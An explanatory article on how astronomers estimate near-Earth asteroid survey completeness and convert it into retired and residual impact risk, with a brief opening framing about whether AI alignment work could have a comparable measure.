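# Asteroid survey completeness as a measure of catastrophic risk retired, and whether AI alignment could have an equivalent

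## Near-Earth asteroids, the catalogue and the two survey goals

Near-Earth asteroids are rocky bodies whose orbits around the Sun bring them close to Earth, and very occasionally one hits it. Planetary defence is the effort to find these asteroids, predict their paths and, if one is on course for Earth, deflect it or evacuate the area at risk. Most of the work so far has gone into finding them, and astronomers report their progress as the percentage of asteroids above a certain size that they have found.

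NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) counts 873 known asteroids larger than 1 km and estimates that about 50 more remain to be found. Above 140 m, it counts 11,343 and estimates that 14,000 remain. Astronomers had therefore found roughly 95% of an estimated 920 asteroids above 1 km and 45% of an estimated 25,300 above 140 m. The catalogue of all sizes grows every week. By the start of December 2026, it held 43,227 near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets, according to the European Space Agency's own tally in its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

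The 50 and the 14,000 are estimates, and astronomers disagree about them. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are 20,000 ± 2,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 m, which would raise the share found from 45% to about 57%.

### Which objects belong in the catalogue

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within about 195 million km of the Sun, or 1.3 times the Earth-Sun distance. The definition depends on the orbit, so an NEO can be far beyond Mars at times. NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) counts comets only if they also orbit the Sun in less than 200 years.

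Most NEOs began as fragments in the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) describes how they get here. Faint forces from sunlight slowly push a fragment inward or outward until it enters a resonance, a zone where a planet's regular tug stretches its orbit. The stretched orbit eventually reaches the inner planets. Objects that leave the belt through its two most powerful resonances typically last about two million years. Most fall into the Sun, and only a small fraction hit Earth.

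A potentially hazardous object (PHO) is an NEO whose orbit passes within 7.5 million km of Earth's orbit, or 0.05 times the Earth-Sun distance. Astronomers measure this gap where the two orbits come closest, regardless of where the object and Earth are along them. CNEOS also excludes asteroids smaller than about 140 m.

The gap between an asteroid's orbit and Earth's is rarely small enough for a collision. In the model that NASA's 2003 team used, about 21% of NEOs meet the 0.05 AU criterion. For about 1%, the gap is smaller than the distance from Earth to the Moon. For one in 4,000, it is smaller than Earth's radius, and even these asteroids can hit Earth only if both reach the same point at the same time.

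### From a moving dot to a hundred-year forecast

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and software looks for asteroids by picking out the dots that have shifted slightly against the stars. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona does this with a camera whose field is more than four times as wide as the full Moon. Nesvorný and colleagues count 11,934 different NEOs detected by the survey's Mount Lemmon telescope between May 2016 and June 2022. The telescope missed many others, because an asteroid may never enter the field of view, may be too faint when it does, or may move so fast that its light smears into a trail.

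One night of positions fits many possible orbits, so other telescopes have to observe the object again. Observatories and amateurs send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearinghouse, which had received about 500 million observations by NASA's December 2025 count. CNEOS, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs for NASA, then finds the ellipse that best fits all the measurements of the object. According to JPL's *Asteroid Watch*, the fit improves greatly as observations accumulate, until astronomers can predict the object's position years or decades ahead.

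The fit is never perfect, because every measured position has a small error. CNEOS therefore has a most likely orbit surrounded by a cloud of others that agree almost as well with the observations. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) describes how CNEOS checks whether any orbit in the cloud leads to Earth. From 2002 CNEOS used a program called Sentry, which placed "virtual asteroids" at even intervals along a line through the cloud and ran each one forward a hundred years under the gravity of the Sun and planets. When one came near Earth, further calculations examined the points between the virtual asteroids and estimated the probability of an impact.

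The newer version, Sentry-II, draws thousands of points at random from the whole cloud and can detect possible impacts with odds as low as a few in 10 million. Unlike the first program, it can also automatically include the tiny, steady push that a spinning asteroid gets when its day side warms up and then radiates the heat away after turning into night. The push hardly matters over a few years, but over decades it can change the asteroid's path considerably.

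Astronomers needed better measurements of Apophis, an asteroid roughly 340 m across that will pass close to Earth in 2029, before they could rule out an impact. A close pass changes an asteroid's orbit, so a small error in its predicted position beforehand becomes a large one afterwards. In March 2021, radar stations at Goldstone and Green Bank bounced signals off Apophis to measure its distance and speed. Combined with the telescope data, these measurements cut the uncertainty in its predicted 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few. That ruled out the remaining impact scenarios, including one in 2068, as ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports, and Apophis came off the risk list.

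The risk list contains every known object with a nonzero chance of impact, and it had 2,221 entries in ESA's December 2026 figures. Most such objects are very small, and their impact probabilities are typically far below 1%, according to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*. JPL knows of no significant threat of impact for the next hundred years or more.

### Brightness and size

Both survey thresholds are in metres, but very few asteroids have a measured diameter. Astronomers usually have to infer it from two quantities.

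Absolute magnitude (H) measures how bright an asteroid would look if it were fully lit and one Earth-Sun distance from both the Sun and the observer. A lower H means a brighter and usually larger asteroid. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. Reflected light depends on surface area, which grows with the square of the diameter, so five magnitudes correspond to a factor of 10 in diameter.

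Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects. A small pale asteroid and a large dark one can look equally bright, and albedo is what tells them apart. The conversion, which CNEOS gives in logarithmic form, is:

D = 1329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √albedo

For an object with H = 22, the first part of the formula, 1329 km × 10^(−4.4), is about 53 m. Dividing by the square root of the albedo gives a diameter of 137 m for an albedo of 0.15 and 237 m for an albedo of 0.05. So two asteroids with the same H can differ by a factor of 1.7 in diameter and, at equal density, about five in mass. H itself is typically uncertain by half a magnitude, which changes the diameter by about another quarter.

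Both albedos in the example are realistic. An infrared telescope records the heat an asteroid gives off, which makes it possible to separate size from reflectivity. Nesvorný and colleagues used such data from NASA's WISE satellite to reconstruct the mix of albedos among NEOs. They found that two overlapping groups fit the mix well, a dark one with albedos clustering near 3% and a brighter one near 17%.

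Without an infrared measurement, astronomers assume an average albedo, usually 14%. At that albedo, a diameter of 140 m corresponds to H = 22.0 and 1 km to H = 17.75, and in practice astronomers use these brightness limits in place of the size limits. This misclassifies some objects, because a dark asteroid 200 m wide can be too faint to count as "larger than 140 m", while a very reflective one 110 m wide is counted.

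The catalogue counts can go down. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) listed 874 objects larger than 1 km and 11,373 larger than 140 m. By December, the first count had fallen by one and the second by thirty, although the catalogue of all sizes had grown by 230. Better brightness measurements probably reduced the estimated sizes of some objects to below these thresholds.

### How often asteroids hit

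NASA's 2003 team used an average chance of about 1.6 in a billion per year that any one NEO hits Earth. Multiplying that chance by the number of NEOs of a given size gives the impact rate for that size. The team estimated that there are about 1,100 NEOs larger than 1 km, which gives one impact in roughly half a million years. It estimated that there are about half a million objects just large enough to get through the atmosphere, between 50 and 100 m across, and that one hits Earth about once in a thousand years. The same calculation for the 25,300 objects above 140 m in NASA's 2025 figures gives one impact in about 25,000 years.

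These are averages, and an impact does not become "due" when the interval has passed. The chance of an impact in any given century is about 1 in 5,000 for an asteroid above 1 km, 1 in 250 for one above 140 m, and 1 in 10 for one above the 50 to 100 m limit. Small impacts are the most common because small asteroids are much more numerous. In the team's population model, halving the diameter multiplies the number of objects by about five.

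### The two goals, and what they measure

In 1992 a report to NASA recommended a "Spaceguard Survey" that would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than 1 km within 25 years. A second report, in 1995, estimated that 15 years would be enough. In 1998 NASA adopted the first formal goal, which was to find and catalogue, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km in diameter.

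By 2003 the searchers had found more than half of them, and NASA asked its team whether to look for smaller objects. The team recommended cataloguing 90% of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 m. Congress set the second goal in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which directed NASA to detect, track, catalogue and characterise near-Earth objects at least 140 m across, and to reach 90% completeness within 15 years. NASA missed that deadline, which fell at the end of 2020.

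Both goals set a level of completeness, which is the number of objects found above a size threshold divided by a statistical estimate of how many exist. Congress acknowledged this reliance on an estimate in the Act by measuring the 90% against a predicted population.

Completeness counts every object above the threshold equally, although a 2 km asteroid would do vastly more damage than a 150 m one. The first recommendation of NASA's 2003 team was therefore to state future goals in terms of the statistical risk that a search eliminates. An undiscovered asteroid's contribution to the expected number of deaths per year is its annual chance of hitting Earth multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Once astronomers find the asteroid and verify that it will miss Earth for the next century, they remove its contribution from the total.

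Residual risk is the expected casualties per year from objects not yet found. Retired risk is the part of the original expected casualties attributed to objects since found and shown not to be on course to hit Earth. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose undiscovered asteroids originally accounted for 100 expected deaths a year. Surveys then found 10% of them, which had accounted for 80 of those deaths, and showed that none was on course to hit Earth. Completeness would be 10%, retired risk 80 deaths a year and residual risk 20. An asteroid found to be heading for Earth would count toward neither, because it has been found but is still a threat.

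Some people who work on AI would like a number of this kind for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An alignment failure is a behaviour or learned objective that departs from what they intended. Developers already search for such failures and correct many of those they find, but a list of corrected failures doesn't show how many others remain or how much harm those could do. A company or regulator needs to know both to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

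## Estimating how many asteroids remain unfound

Anyone can check NASA's count of 11,343 known asteroids above 140 m against the catalogue. The estimated total of 25,300 includes thousands that no telescope has detected, so astronomers have to infer the total from the asteroids they have found.

Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain unfound in two main ways. One is to check how often a survey detects asteroids already in the catalogue. The other is to work out which asteroids a particular telescope could detect, then scale up its detections to account for the rest.

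### Counting the repeats

Suppose a survey detects 100 asteroids in some size range and 80 of them are already in the catalogue. If the survey was equally likely to detect known and unknown asteroids, the catalogue contains about 80% of all asteroids of that size. If the catalogue lists 800, about 1,000 exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tags in the next.

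The re-detection ratio is the share of detected asteroids that were already known. Astronomers can use it without knowing how sensitive the telescope is, because a less sensitive one would detect fewer asteroids of a given size, but about the same share of them would already be known.

Surveys are less likely to detect unknown asteroids than known ones, because some orbits are much harder to observe than others. For example, if an asteroid takes almost exactly two years to circle the Sun, Earth is at nearly the same point in its own orbit each time the asteroid returns to the inner part of its orbit. If the asteroid is hard to see from that point, it will stay hard to see for decades, so if one survey misses it for this reason, the next probably will too.

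A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 asteroids, 800 are on easy orbits, where any survey has a 90% chance of detecting them, and 200 are on hard orbits, where the chance is 10%. The first survey finds 720 easy asteroids and 20 hard ones, so the catalogue is 74% complete. A second survey detects the same number of each, but 648 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones are already known. The re-detection ratio is 650 out of 740, or 88%. Anyone who took this for the completeness would put the total at about 840 and conclude that the first survey had missed about 100 asteroids, when it had missed 260.

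The planetary scientist Alan Harris and his co-authors correct for this by simulation. *The population of near-Earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021), by Harris and Paul Chodas of JPL, uses 100,000 synthetic orbits. The researchers know how many asteroids they put into a simulated survey, so they can compare its true completeness with its re-detection ratio. In the example above, a simulation would show that a ratio of 88% corresponds to a completeness of 74%. The correction works only if the synthetic population contains the right share of orbits that make asteroids hard to detect.

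The method also needs many repeat detections. *NEOMOD 2* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2023) reports that there are enough between about H 17 and H 24, or diameters from 1.4 km down to 56 m at the usual albedo of 14%. Both survey thresholds fall within this range. For smaller objects, Harris and Chodas had to extend their completeness curve with an assumed slope.

### Working out what a telescope could see

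Bias correction starts from a single telescope's detections. If the telescope had a 70% chance of detecting each asteroid of a given size and orbit, and it detected 70, about 100 exist. Estimating that chance for every combination of size and orbit is the hard part. Nesvorný and colleagues did this for the Catalina Sky Survey's Mount Lemmon telescope when building their model NEOMOD2, using observations from 2013 to 2022.

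The team first estimated the chance of detecting an asteroid in a single set of images. Astronomers can predict where known asteroids will be on a given night, so they can tell when the software has missed one. For each of 223,865 usable sets of images, the team had a list of the known asteroids that should have appeared and a record of which ones the software had detected. Most were main-belt asteroids, which work well as test objects. The team then calculated, for each night, how the detection rate fell as asteroids got fainter. It was above 95% for bright asteroids and dropped steeply near the telescope's limit. They excluded nights with fewer than 250 asteroids because the rate would have been too uncertain.

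The team corrected separately for asteroid speed. Detection improved slightly with speed up to about 3.5 degrees a day, probably because the software confuses very slow asteroids with faint stars. Above that speed, detection got worse because the light smears across more of the image. The team left out asteroids faster than 10 degrees a day because there were too few examples to measure the drop in detection.

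The next task was to get from one set of images to a decade of them. The team divided the possible near-Earth orbits into thousands of bins and put 10,000 test objects in each. For every object they calculated which images it would have appeared in, how bright it would have been and how fast it would have moved. If the chances of detecting it in successive sets of images are ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the chance of detecting it at least once is:

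P = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ)

An object with a 2% chance of being detected in each of 100 sets therefore has an 87% chance overall, while an object that never enters the field of view has no chance. For the largest asteroids, several kilometres across, the average chance was above 70% on most orbits. It was lower on orbits that stay close to the Sun and dipped where the orbital period was a whole number of years.

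Dividing detections by P is unreliable where P is small and impossible where it is zero, so the team also used simulated populations. NEOs leave the asteroid belt through a limited number of exits, mostly resonances. The team simulated 100,000 asteroids leaving through each of eleven exits and took a twelfth group, comets, from earlier work. Asteroids from the same exit spread over near-Earth orbits in a characteristic pattern. The team could therefore estimate each exit's contribution from detections on easily observed orbits, then use the patterns to estimate how many asteroids are on orbits that the telescope can hardly see.

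The model has 30 adjustable parameters. Twenty-two set the contributions of the exits, which differ between large and small asteroids, six describe how numbers rise towards fainter magnitudes, and two describe how close to the Sun an asteroid can come before it falls apart. For any choice of parameters, the model gives a number N of asteroids in each bin, and the telescope should have detected λ = N × P of them. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the actual detections, n, most probable, by maximising this sum over all bins:

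ln L = Σ (n ln λ − λ)

Once it has found them, the team drops P from the calculation and is left with the estimated true population.

Nesvorný and colleagues checked their result by comparing the detections it predicted with the real ones. Down to H 25, the difference was not statistically significant. Among fainter objects, mostly 9 to 36 m across, the telescope had detected 20 to 30% more than predicted on orbits fairly similar to Earth's. They think these are fragments of larger asteroids that Earth's gravity tore apart during close passes, a source missing from their list of twelve. The comparison can reveal a missing source only if that source supplies asteroids to orbits the telescope can observe.

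### How many are left above 1 km

For asteroids brighter than H 17.75, the usual stand-in for 1 km, the two methods agree closely. Harris and Chodas estimated a total of about 940 from re-detections, and NEOMOD2 gives 936 ± 29. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (Deienno, Denneau and colleagues, 2024) applies the NEOMOD method to a different survey and gives 964, with an uncertainty of just under 30. ATLAS scans the whole sky for asteroids that may be about to hit Earth, using two telescopes in Hawaii, one in Chile and one in South Africa. These telescopes can't detect objects as faint as those Mount Lemmon can, but they cover much more of the sky, which makes them better for estimating the number of large asteroids.

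The estimated totals differ by only 3%, but the estimates of how many remain unfound vary much more, because each is a small difference between two large numbers. Harris and Chodas estimated that about 40 remained beyond the 898 such asteroids then known. NEOMOD2 leaves between 44 and 123, and the ATLAS estimate leaves about 114. The corresponding completeness figures are about 96%, 91% and 88%. NASA's current estimate of 50 unfound asteroids is towards the low end.

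There is a good argument for the low end. The NEOMOD2 and ATLAS papers both acknowledge that re-detection may be more accurate for large asteroids. Their bias correction counts each asteroid only once, and with fewer than a thousand to count, the estimates are uncertain. When Deienno and colleagues analysed the four ATLAS telescopes separately, for example, they got totals of 883, 947, 973 and 1,047. The lowest and highest totals, which correspond to 96% and 81% completeness, came from the two southern telescopes, each of which had been running for about a year.

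The argument for a higher number is that the missing asteroids seem to be on the orbits that surveys are worst at covering. Nesvorný and colleagues ran a simulated population of large NEOs through 28 telescope-years of Catalina observations and found that about 4% never appeared in an image. Some stayed out of view because of the timing of their orbits. Others were well placed only when they were in the southern sky, which is hard to see from Catalina's telescopes in Arizona. Actual discoveries are consistent with this. Of seven large NEOs found in 2022 and 2023, five had orbits tilted by more than 30 degrees. One of them, 2022 RX3, has an orbit tilted by about 71 degrees, and the ATLAS telescope in Chile found it during the telescope's first year of operation.

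The stated uncertainties are probably too small. Those of NEOMOD2 and the ATLAS model omit errors in the measured detection efficiency, which can be significant. The first version of NEOMOD, which used older Catalina data and an earlier analysis of the telescopes' efficiency, gave 1,010 ± 19. NEOMOD2's estimate was 74 lower, well outside that margin, and Nesvorný and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to slightly inaccurate efficiency figures in the first version. A 2021 analysis of a single year of ATLAS data, by Heinze and co-authors, gave a total of only 787, fewer than astronomers already knew about.

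In 2017, Harris discovered that a rounding error in H had inflated his estimates. Correcting it cut the estimated number of large asteroids still unfound from about 100 to under 40. Older versions of the catalogue gave H to one decimal place, while astronomers sort asteroids into bins half a magnitude wide. An asteroid listed at 17.5 goes into the bin that starts at 17.5, although its unrounded H could be anything from 17.45 to 17.55, so the bin really starts at 17.45. This shift of 0.05 magnitudes is only about 2% in diameter, but on NEOMOD2's figures it moves about 40 asteroids across the 1 km line, a small share of the total but a large share of those still unfound.

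Revisions to H have also been lowering the known count, because the revised values are fainter on average. Harris and Chodas counted 898 known objects brighter than H 17.75 in August 2020, Nesvorný and colleagues counted 854 in October 2022, and Harris and Chodas counted 805 in March 2023. Other teams counted about 850 in 2023, so part of the last drop probably comes from Harris and Chodas's choice of magnitudes.

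A revision of this kind should change the estimated total and the known count by about the same factor, so completeness should stay about the same if both numbers use the same magnitudes. Dividing the 805 known asteroids by NEOMOD2's original total of 936 mixes the two sets of magnitudes and gives 86%, which wrongly suggests that completeness fell. Nesvorný and colleagues recommend scaling the total down by the same factor as the known count, to about 882, which brings completeness back to 91%.

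### When the catalogue is larger than the total

NEOMOD3 gives an estimate of 830 ± 60 NEOs larger than 1 km. NASA's catalogue count is 873, for an apparent completeness of 105%.

NASA's figure is higher because it is essentially a count of asteroids brighter than H 17.75, whereas NEOMOD3 estimates how many are more than 1 km across. Small asteroids outnumber large ones, so a count by brightness includes more reflective asteroids under 1 km than it misses dark ones over 1 km. NEOMOD3 takes its magnitudes from NEOMOD2, so the drop from 936 to 830 comes entirely from converting brightness into size.

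The effect on which asteroids enter the sample is even stronger. Nesvorný and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a quarter of the asteroids of any given size are dark, with an albedo of 3%, and the rest have an albedo of about 17%. In that case, only 2.5% of asteroids of a given brightness are dark, because a dark asteroid has to be more than twice as wide as a reflective one to look equally bright, and there are far fewer asteroids of that size.

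Converting brightness to diameter adds further uncertainty, because it relies on albedos from only 428 NEOs that the WISE satellite detected while it still had coolant. Depending on how the team modelled the albedos, the estimated number of NEOs ranged from 779 to 891 above 1 km and from 18,000 to 22,100 above 140 m. The respective margins of ±60 and ±2,000 mainly reflect this spread.

A completeness figure is meaningful only if the found asteroids and the estimated total are counted in the same way. At 1 km the mismatch is obvious, because completeness comes out at 105%. The 57% that NEOMOD3's total implies for asteroids above 140 m contains the same mismatch, even though it looks plausible. NASA's 11,343 are mostly asteroids brighter than H 22, and interpolating between the totals in NEOMOD2 gives about 21,200 of those. On that basis, completeness is about 54%.

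### How many are left above 140 m

Estimates diverge much more at this size. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023) produced one of them with a different kind of calculation, made to estimate which asteroids would already be in the catalogue when NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope starts work. The team created a synthetic population with 25,000 asteroids above 140 m and simulated past asteroid surveys in 30-day steps. In each step, an asteroid had a certain chance of discovery if it was bright enough and in the part of the sky that surveys were covering. The team adjusted these settings until the number of simulated discoveries roughly matched the real catalogue.

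| Estimate | Large asteroids | Around 140 m | Completeness around 140 m, and date of catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Chodas (re-detection) | 940 with H < 17.75 | 21,700 with H < 22.25 | 44%, August 2020 |
| NEOMOD2 (Catalina) | 936 ± 29 with H < 17.75 | 24,900 with H < 22.25 | 44%, October 2022 |
| ATLAS | 964 with H < 17.75 | 30,600 ± 800 with H < 22.25 | 36%, February 2023 |
| NEOMOD3 (Catalina and WISE) | 830 ± 60 over 1 km | 20,000 ± 2,000 over 140 m | none given |
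| Known Object Model | 997 ± 39 over 1 km | 25,000 over 140 m (assumed) | 38%, end of 2022 |

The two 44% figures in the table agree less than they seem to, because Harris and Chodas divided a smaller catalogue by a smaller total. With the early 2023 catalogue, which held 11,032 objects brighter than H 22.25, they would have got about 51%, ignoring the changes in H. A completeness percentage is of little use without a date, because the catalogue keeps growing.

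Every synthetic asteroid in the simulation by Grav and colleagues has a known diameter, so their 38% involves no mismatch between brightness and size. However, they took the total of 25,000 as an input from a 2017 NASA study, and their margin of ±0.3 percentage points covers only the variation between ten random versions of the same population. They also think their population probably contains too many asteroids near the 140 m limit, which would make 38% too low. The simulation leaves out some specialised searches, including one with the WISE satellite that found at least 55 asteroids larger than 1 km, or about six percentage points of completeness at that size.

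To see what the disagreement means in practice, take NASA's count of 11,343 and divide it by three of the totals:

| Estimated total | Completeness | Still to be found |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 57% | 8,700 |
| 25,000 | 45% | 13,700 |
| 30,600 | 37% | 19,300 |

The highest estimate of the total is about one and a half times the lowest, but the number still to be found, which is what matters for the remaining danger, more than doubles.

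Some of this spread comes from the estimates using different size limits. The 30,600 includes everything down to H 22.25, which is about 126 m at 14% albedo. For H 22.02, which corresponds to 140 m, Deienno and colleagues estimate 26,460. Dividing the same 11,343 by that gives a current completeness of 43%, compared with 54% from NEOMOD2, which uses roughly the same limit. Revisions to H since 2022 could move both percentages by a few points.

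The upper half of that range seems more likely. ATLAS detects few asteroids this faint, and Deienno and colleagues say that Catalina's data should give the more precise estimate for anything fainter than H 19. If so, NASA's 45% is slightly too low.

Grav and colleagues argue for a different brightness limit, because a very dark asteroid 140 m across can be as faint as H 24. They cite an earlier analysis of WISE data, which found that surveys would have to find 90% of all objects brighter than H 23 to be sure of finding 90% of asteroids larger than 140 m. Using Harris and Chodas's figures, they estimate about 39,500 objects brighter than H 23. Astronomers had found about 13,400 of these, or 34%, by 2023. Moving the brightness limit by one magnitude changes the completeness estimate about as much as switching from one population model to another.

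### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have not settled the disagreement. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) averages published completeness figures to get 46%, and infers a total of 22,800 asteroids above 140 m. It also reports that 11,186 are known, which would be 49% of that total. The two percentages probably differ because the published figures refer to older catalogues of about 10,500 objects. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), a paper on telescope design, gives round completeness figures of 95% for kilometre-sized asteroids, 40% between 140 m and 1 km, and 10% between 45 and 140 m. It doesn't derive a new total.

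*A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*, which appeared in December 2025, models the population of much smaller objects, from centimetres to metres across. It uses a camera network's records of fireballs, the bright trails of objects burning up in the atmosphere. As with telescopes, each detection gets a weight that depends on how likely such an object was to hit Earth and how easily the cameras would have seen it.

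Telescope-based estimates become very uncertain well before they reach such sizes. Estimates of the number of objects larger than about 10 m are 6.5 million (ATLAS), 9.1 million (NEOMOD2) and 24.4 million (Harris and Chodas). By any of these estimates, less than 1% have been catalogued. Nesvorný and colleagues suspect the highest figure is too high because Harris and Chodas implicitly assumed that small and large asteroids have the same distribution of orbits, which is not the case.

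### Whether the unfound asteroids resemble the found ones

All these estimates depend on assumptions about the orbits of undiscovered asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that these orbits are broadly like the known ones, and calls the missing asteroids "known unknowns". A separate population on very different orbits could exist only if every asteroid survey to date shared a bias that nobody has noticed.

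That is a reasonable argument about the population as a whole, and telescopes looking at different parts of the sky do give similar totals for large asteroids. But the share found can still differ slightly between types of orbit. In the simulation by Grav and colleagues, surveys had found 42% of the asteroids above 140 m that stay outside Earth's orbit, 38% of those that cross it and spend most of their time outside, and 35% of those that cross it from the inside. They had found none of the few that stay entirely inside Earth's orbit, because the simulated telescopes looked only at the part of the sky opposite the Sun. Only the two groups that cross Earth's orbit can hit Earth on their present orbits, and surveys had found a slightly smaller share of them than of the asteroids that stay outside.

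## Converting the catalogue into expected deaths

The expected number of deaths depends much more on the size of the missing asteroids than on their orbits. Astronomers therefore calculate the risk separately for each size range and add up the results:

R = Σ f × (1 − C) × F

R is the residual risk, in expected casualties per year. For each size range, f is the number of impacts per year from all objects of that size, C is the completeness, and F is the average number of casualties from one impact. Setting C to zero in every size range gives the risk before any surveys. Subtracting R from that risk gives the retired risk.

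NASA's 2003 team worked with PHOs because practically all impacts come from them. It sorted them into size ranges, each covering a doubling of mass, or an increase of about 26% in diameter. It calculated f by multiplying the estimated number of PHOs in each range by 8.4 in a billion, the average chance per year that a single PHO hits Earth. It estimated C by simulating five more years of observations by LINEAR, a survey in New Mexico that was then the world's most productive.

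Two of the size ranges show what the formula does:

| | Around 250 m | Around 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of PHOs | 2,830 | 21 |
| Average time between impacts | 42,000 years | 5.6 million years |
| People killed or affected per impact | 1.2 million | 1.2 billion |
| Risk before surveys, people per year | 28 | 217 |
| Share still unfound after the simulated surveys | 97% | 16% |
| Residual risk, people per year | 27 | 35 |

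Before surveys, each 2 km object accounts for about 10 expected casualties a year and each 250 m object for about 0.01. Finding one 2 km object therefore retires as much risk as finding a thousand 250 m objects.

The factor 1 − C removes every object that astronomers have found. This assumes that discovered objects contribute negligible risk, as Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) state in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a second NASA study that repeated the 2003 calculation with newer models. The assumption is reasonable for an asteroid whose orbit astronomers know well enough to rule out an impact for the next century.

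The formula also assumes that, within a size range, unfound objects are as likely to hit Earth as found ones. The simulation by Grav and colleagues suggests that the unfound ones are slightly more likely to. Using completeness for PHOs instead of all NEOs should remove much of this error, because it leaves out the many easily found asteroids that never come near Earth's orbit.

### Estimating the casualties from one impact

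Astronomers can check f and C against observations, but F must come almost entirely from models. NASA's 2003 team considered three kinds of damage: the blast around the impact, tsunamis from ocean impacts, and global climate effects.

For the blast, the team used earlier calculations of the radius of destruction for a hard stone asteroid arriving at 20 km/s. Asteroids smaller than about 40 m break up too high to do damage on the ground. Those between 40 and 150 m explode in the air, as one did over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, and larger ones hit the ground. A 250 m asteroid has a radius of destruction of 53.5 km, which gives an area of about 9,000 km², or 0.0018% of Earth's surface. The same share of a world population of 6 billion is 106,000 people.

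This calculation spreads the population evenly over the whole planet, including the oceans. It still gives the right average because about one impact in three is on land, where the population density is about three times the global average. Expected deaths from blasts are highest for asteroids around 80 m across, at about 8 a year, because small asteroids are so numerous.

Tsunamis were harder to model. The team used calculations by Steven Chesley and Steven Ward, who estimated the size of the waves, how far they would run up the shore and how many people live within reach. The expected number of people affected peaks at about 26 a year for asteroids around 250 m across. Most of this comes from waves only a few metres high that reach a kilometre or less inland, and the team expected most people to escape in time. It therefore treated the tsunami figures as a measure of property damage and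 suggested that deaths might be only 10% of the number affected.

A large enough impact could kill people worldwide, because falling debris would start fires and material in the atmosphere would disrupt the climate. The team started from published estimates of the energy required for these global effects and assigned a percentage of the world's population killed to each size range. In its central case, asteroids smaller than about 1.4 km have no global effects. Those around 1.6 km across kill 10% of the population, those around 2 km kill 20%, and the share rises by ten percentage points per size range up to 90% at 10 km. These round numbers are the least certain part of the calculation, and most of the total expected deaths depend on them.

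### What the surveys were expected to achieve

Adding up all the size ranges gives the following totals. The lowest and highest estimates are in brackets.

| Source of damage | Before any surveys, people per year | After the simulated surveys, people per year | Share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 61 (35–106) | 51 (28–86) | 17% |
| Tsunamis (people affected) | 182 (59–379) | 156 (50–323) | 53% |
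| Global effects | 1,011 (322–3,065) | 88 (3–695) | 30% |
| All | 1,254 (416–3,550) | 295 (81–1,105) | 100% |

The central estimate of expected deaths falls by 77%, from 1,254 to 295 a year. But in the same simulation, the surveys find only about 950 of an estimated 20,000 potentially hazardous objects (PHOs) larger than 140 m, a completeness of about 5%.

Almost all of the reduction comes from finding large asteroids. The simulated surveys find 74 of an estimated 87 PHOs larger than about 1.4 km. These 74 are less than half a percent of all PHOs above 140 m, but finding them accounts for about 920 of the 960 expected casualties a year that the surveys retire. Large asteroids are bright, so telescopes can detect them from much further away and have many more chances to see them. The surveys therefore find the most dangerous objects first without targeting them.

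The tsunami figures count people affected rather than deaths, so they understate how effective the surveys are at preventing deaths. If 10% of the people affected die, as NASA's 2003 team suggested, total expected deaths are about 1,090 a year before the surveys and about 155 after them. With the same asteroids found, the surveys then retire 86% of the risk instead of 77%.

*Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council review requested by the US Congress, criticises the 2003 study for using different numbers of tsunami deaths in different parts of the calculation. The review has the same problem when it uses the 2003 data. Its estimate of 1,254 deaths a year before surveys includes all 182 people affected by tsunamis. Its estimate of the remaining risk is 100 deaths a year, assuming that surveys have found 85% of NEOs larger than 1 km. But blasts and tsunamis alone contribute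 206 in the 2003 tables, and finding large asteroids hardly changes that, so the 100 must include only a small fraction of the people affected by tsunamis.

The review also reports a recalculation by Alan Harris, who used a newer estimate of the asteroid population and different assumptions about tsunamis and airbursts. He estimated 1,168 deaths a year before surveys and 91 after, a reduction of 92%.

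### Why the range is so wide

The lowest and highest estimates of the residual risk, 81 and 1,105, differ by a factor of almost 14. About two thirds of the gap comes from global effects, a little over a quarter from tsunamis and only 6% from blasts. Nuclear tests provide good data on blasts, so NASA's 2003 team allowed for only a factor-of-two error in the energy needed to cause a given amount of damage. For global effects it allowed a factor of four either way.

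A factor of four in energy corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in diameter. Global effects start with asteroids around 1 km across in the high estimate and around 2.5 km in the low estimate. Before any surveys, the high estimate of expected deaths from global effects is 3,065 a year, about 10 times the low estimate of 322. After the surveys, the high estimate is 695 a year, more than 200 times the low estimate of 3.

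The range widens because the simulated surveys miss 47% of PHOs around 1 km but only 5% of those around 2.5 km. Astronomers have found nearly all the dangerous asteroids if only the largest can cause a global catastrophe, but many are still missing if 1 km is enough. Surveys lower the risk, but they make the remaining risk more uncertain in relative terms because it depends increasingly on objects near the size threshold for a global catastrophe.

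The team obtained the 81 by adding up all the low damage estimates and the 1,105 by adding up all the high ones, so the bracketed figures are not confidence intervals. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the range also leaves out errors in population and completeness, because the calculation uses the same values for both throughout.

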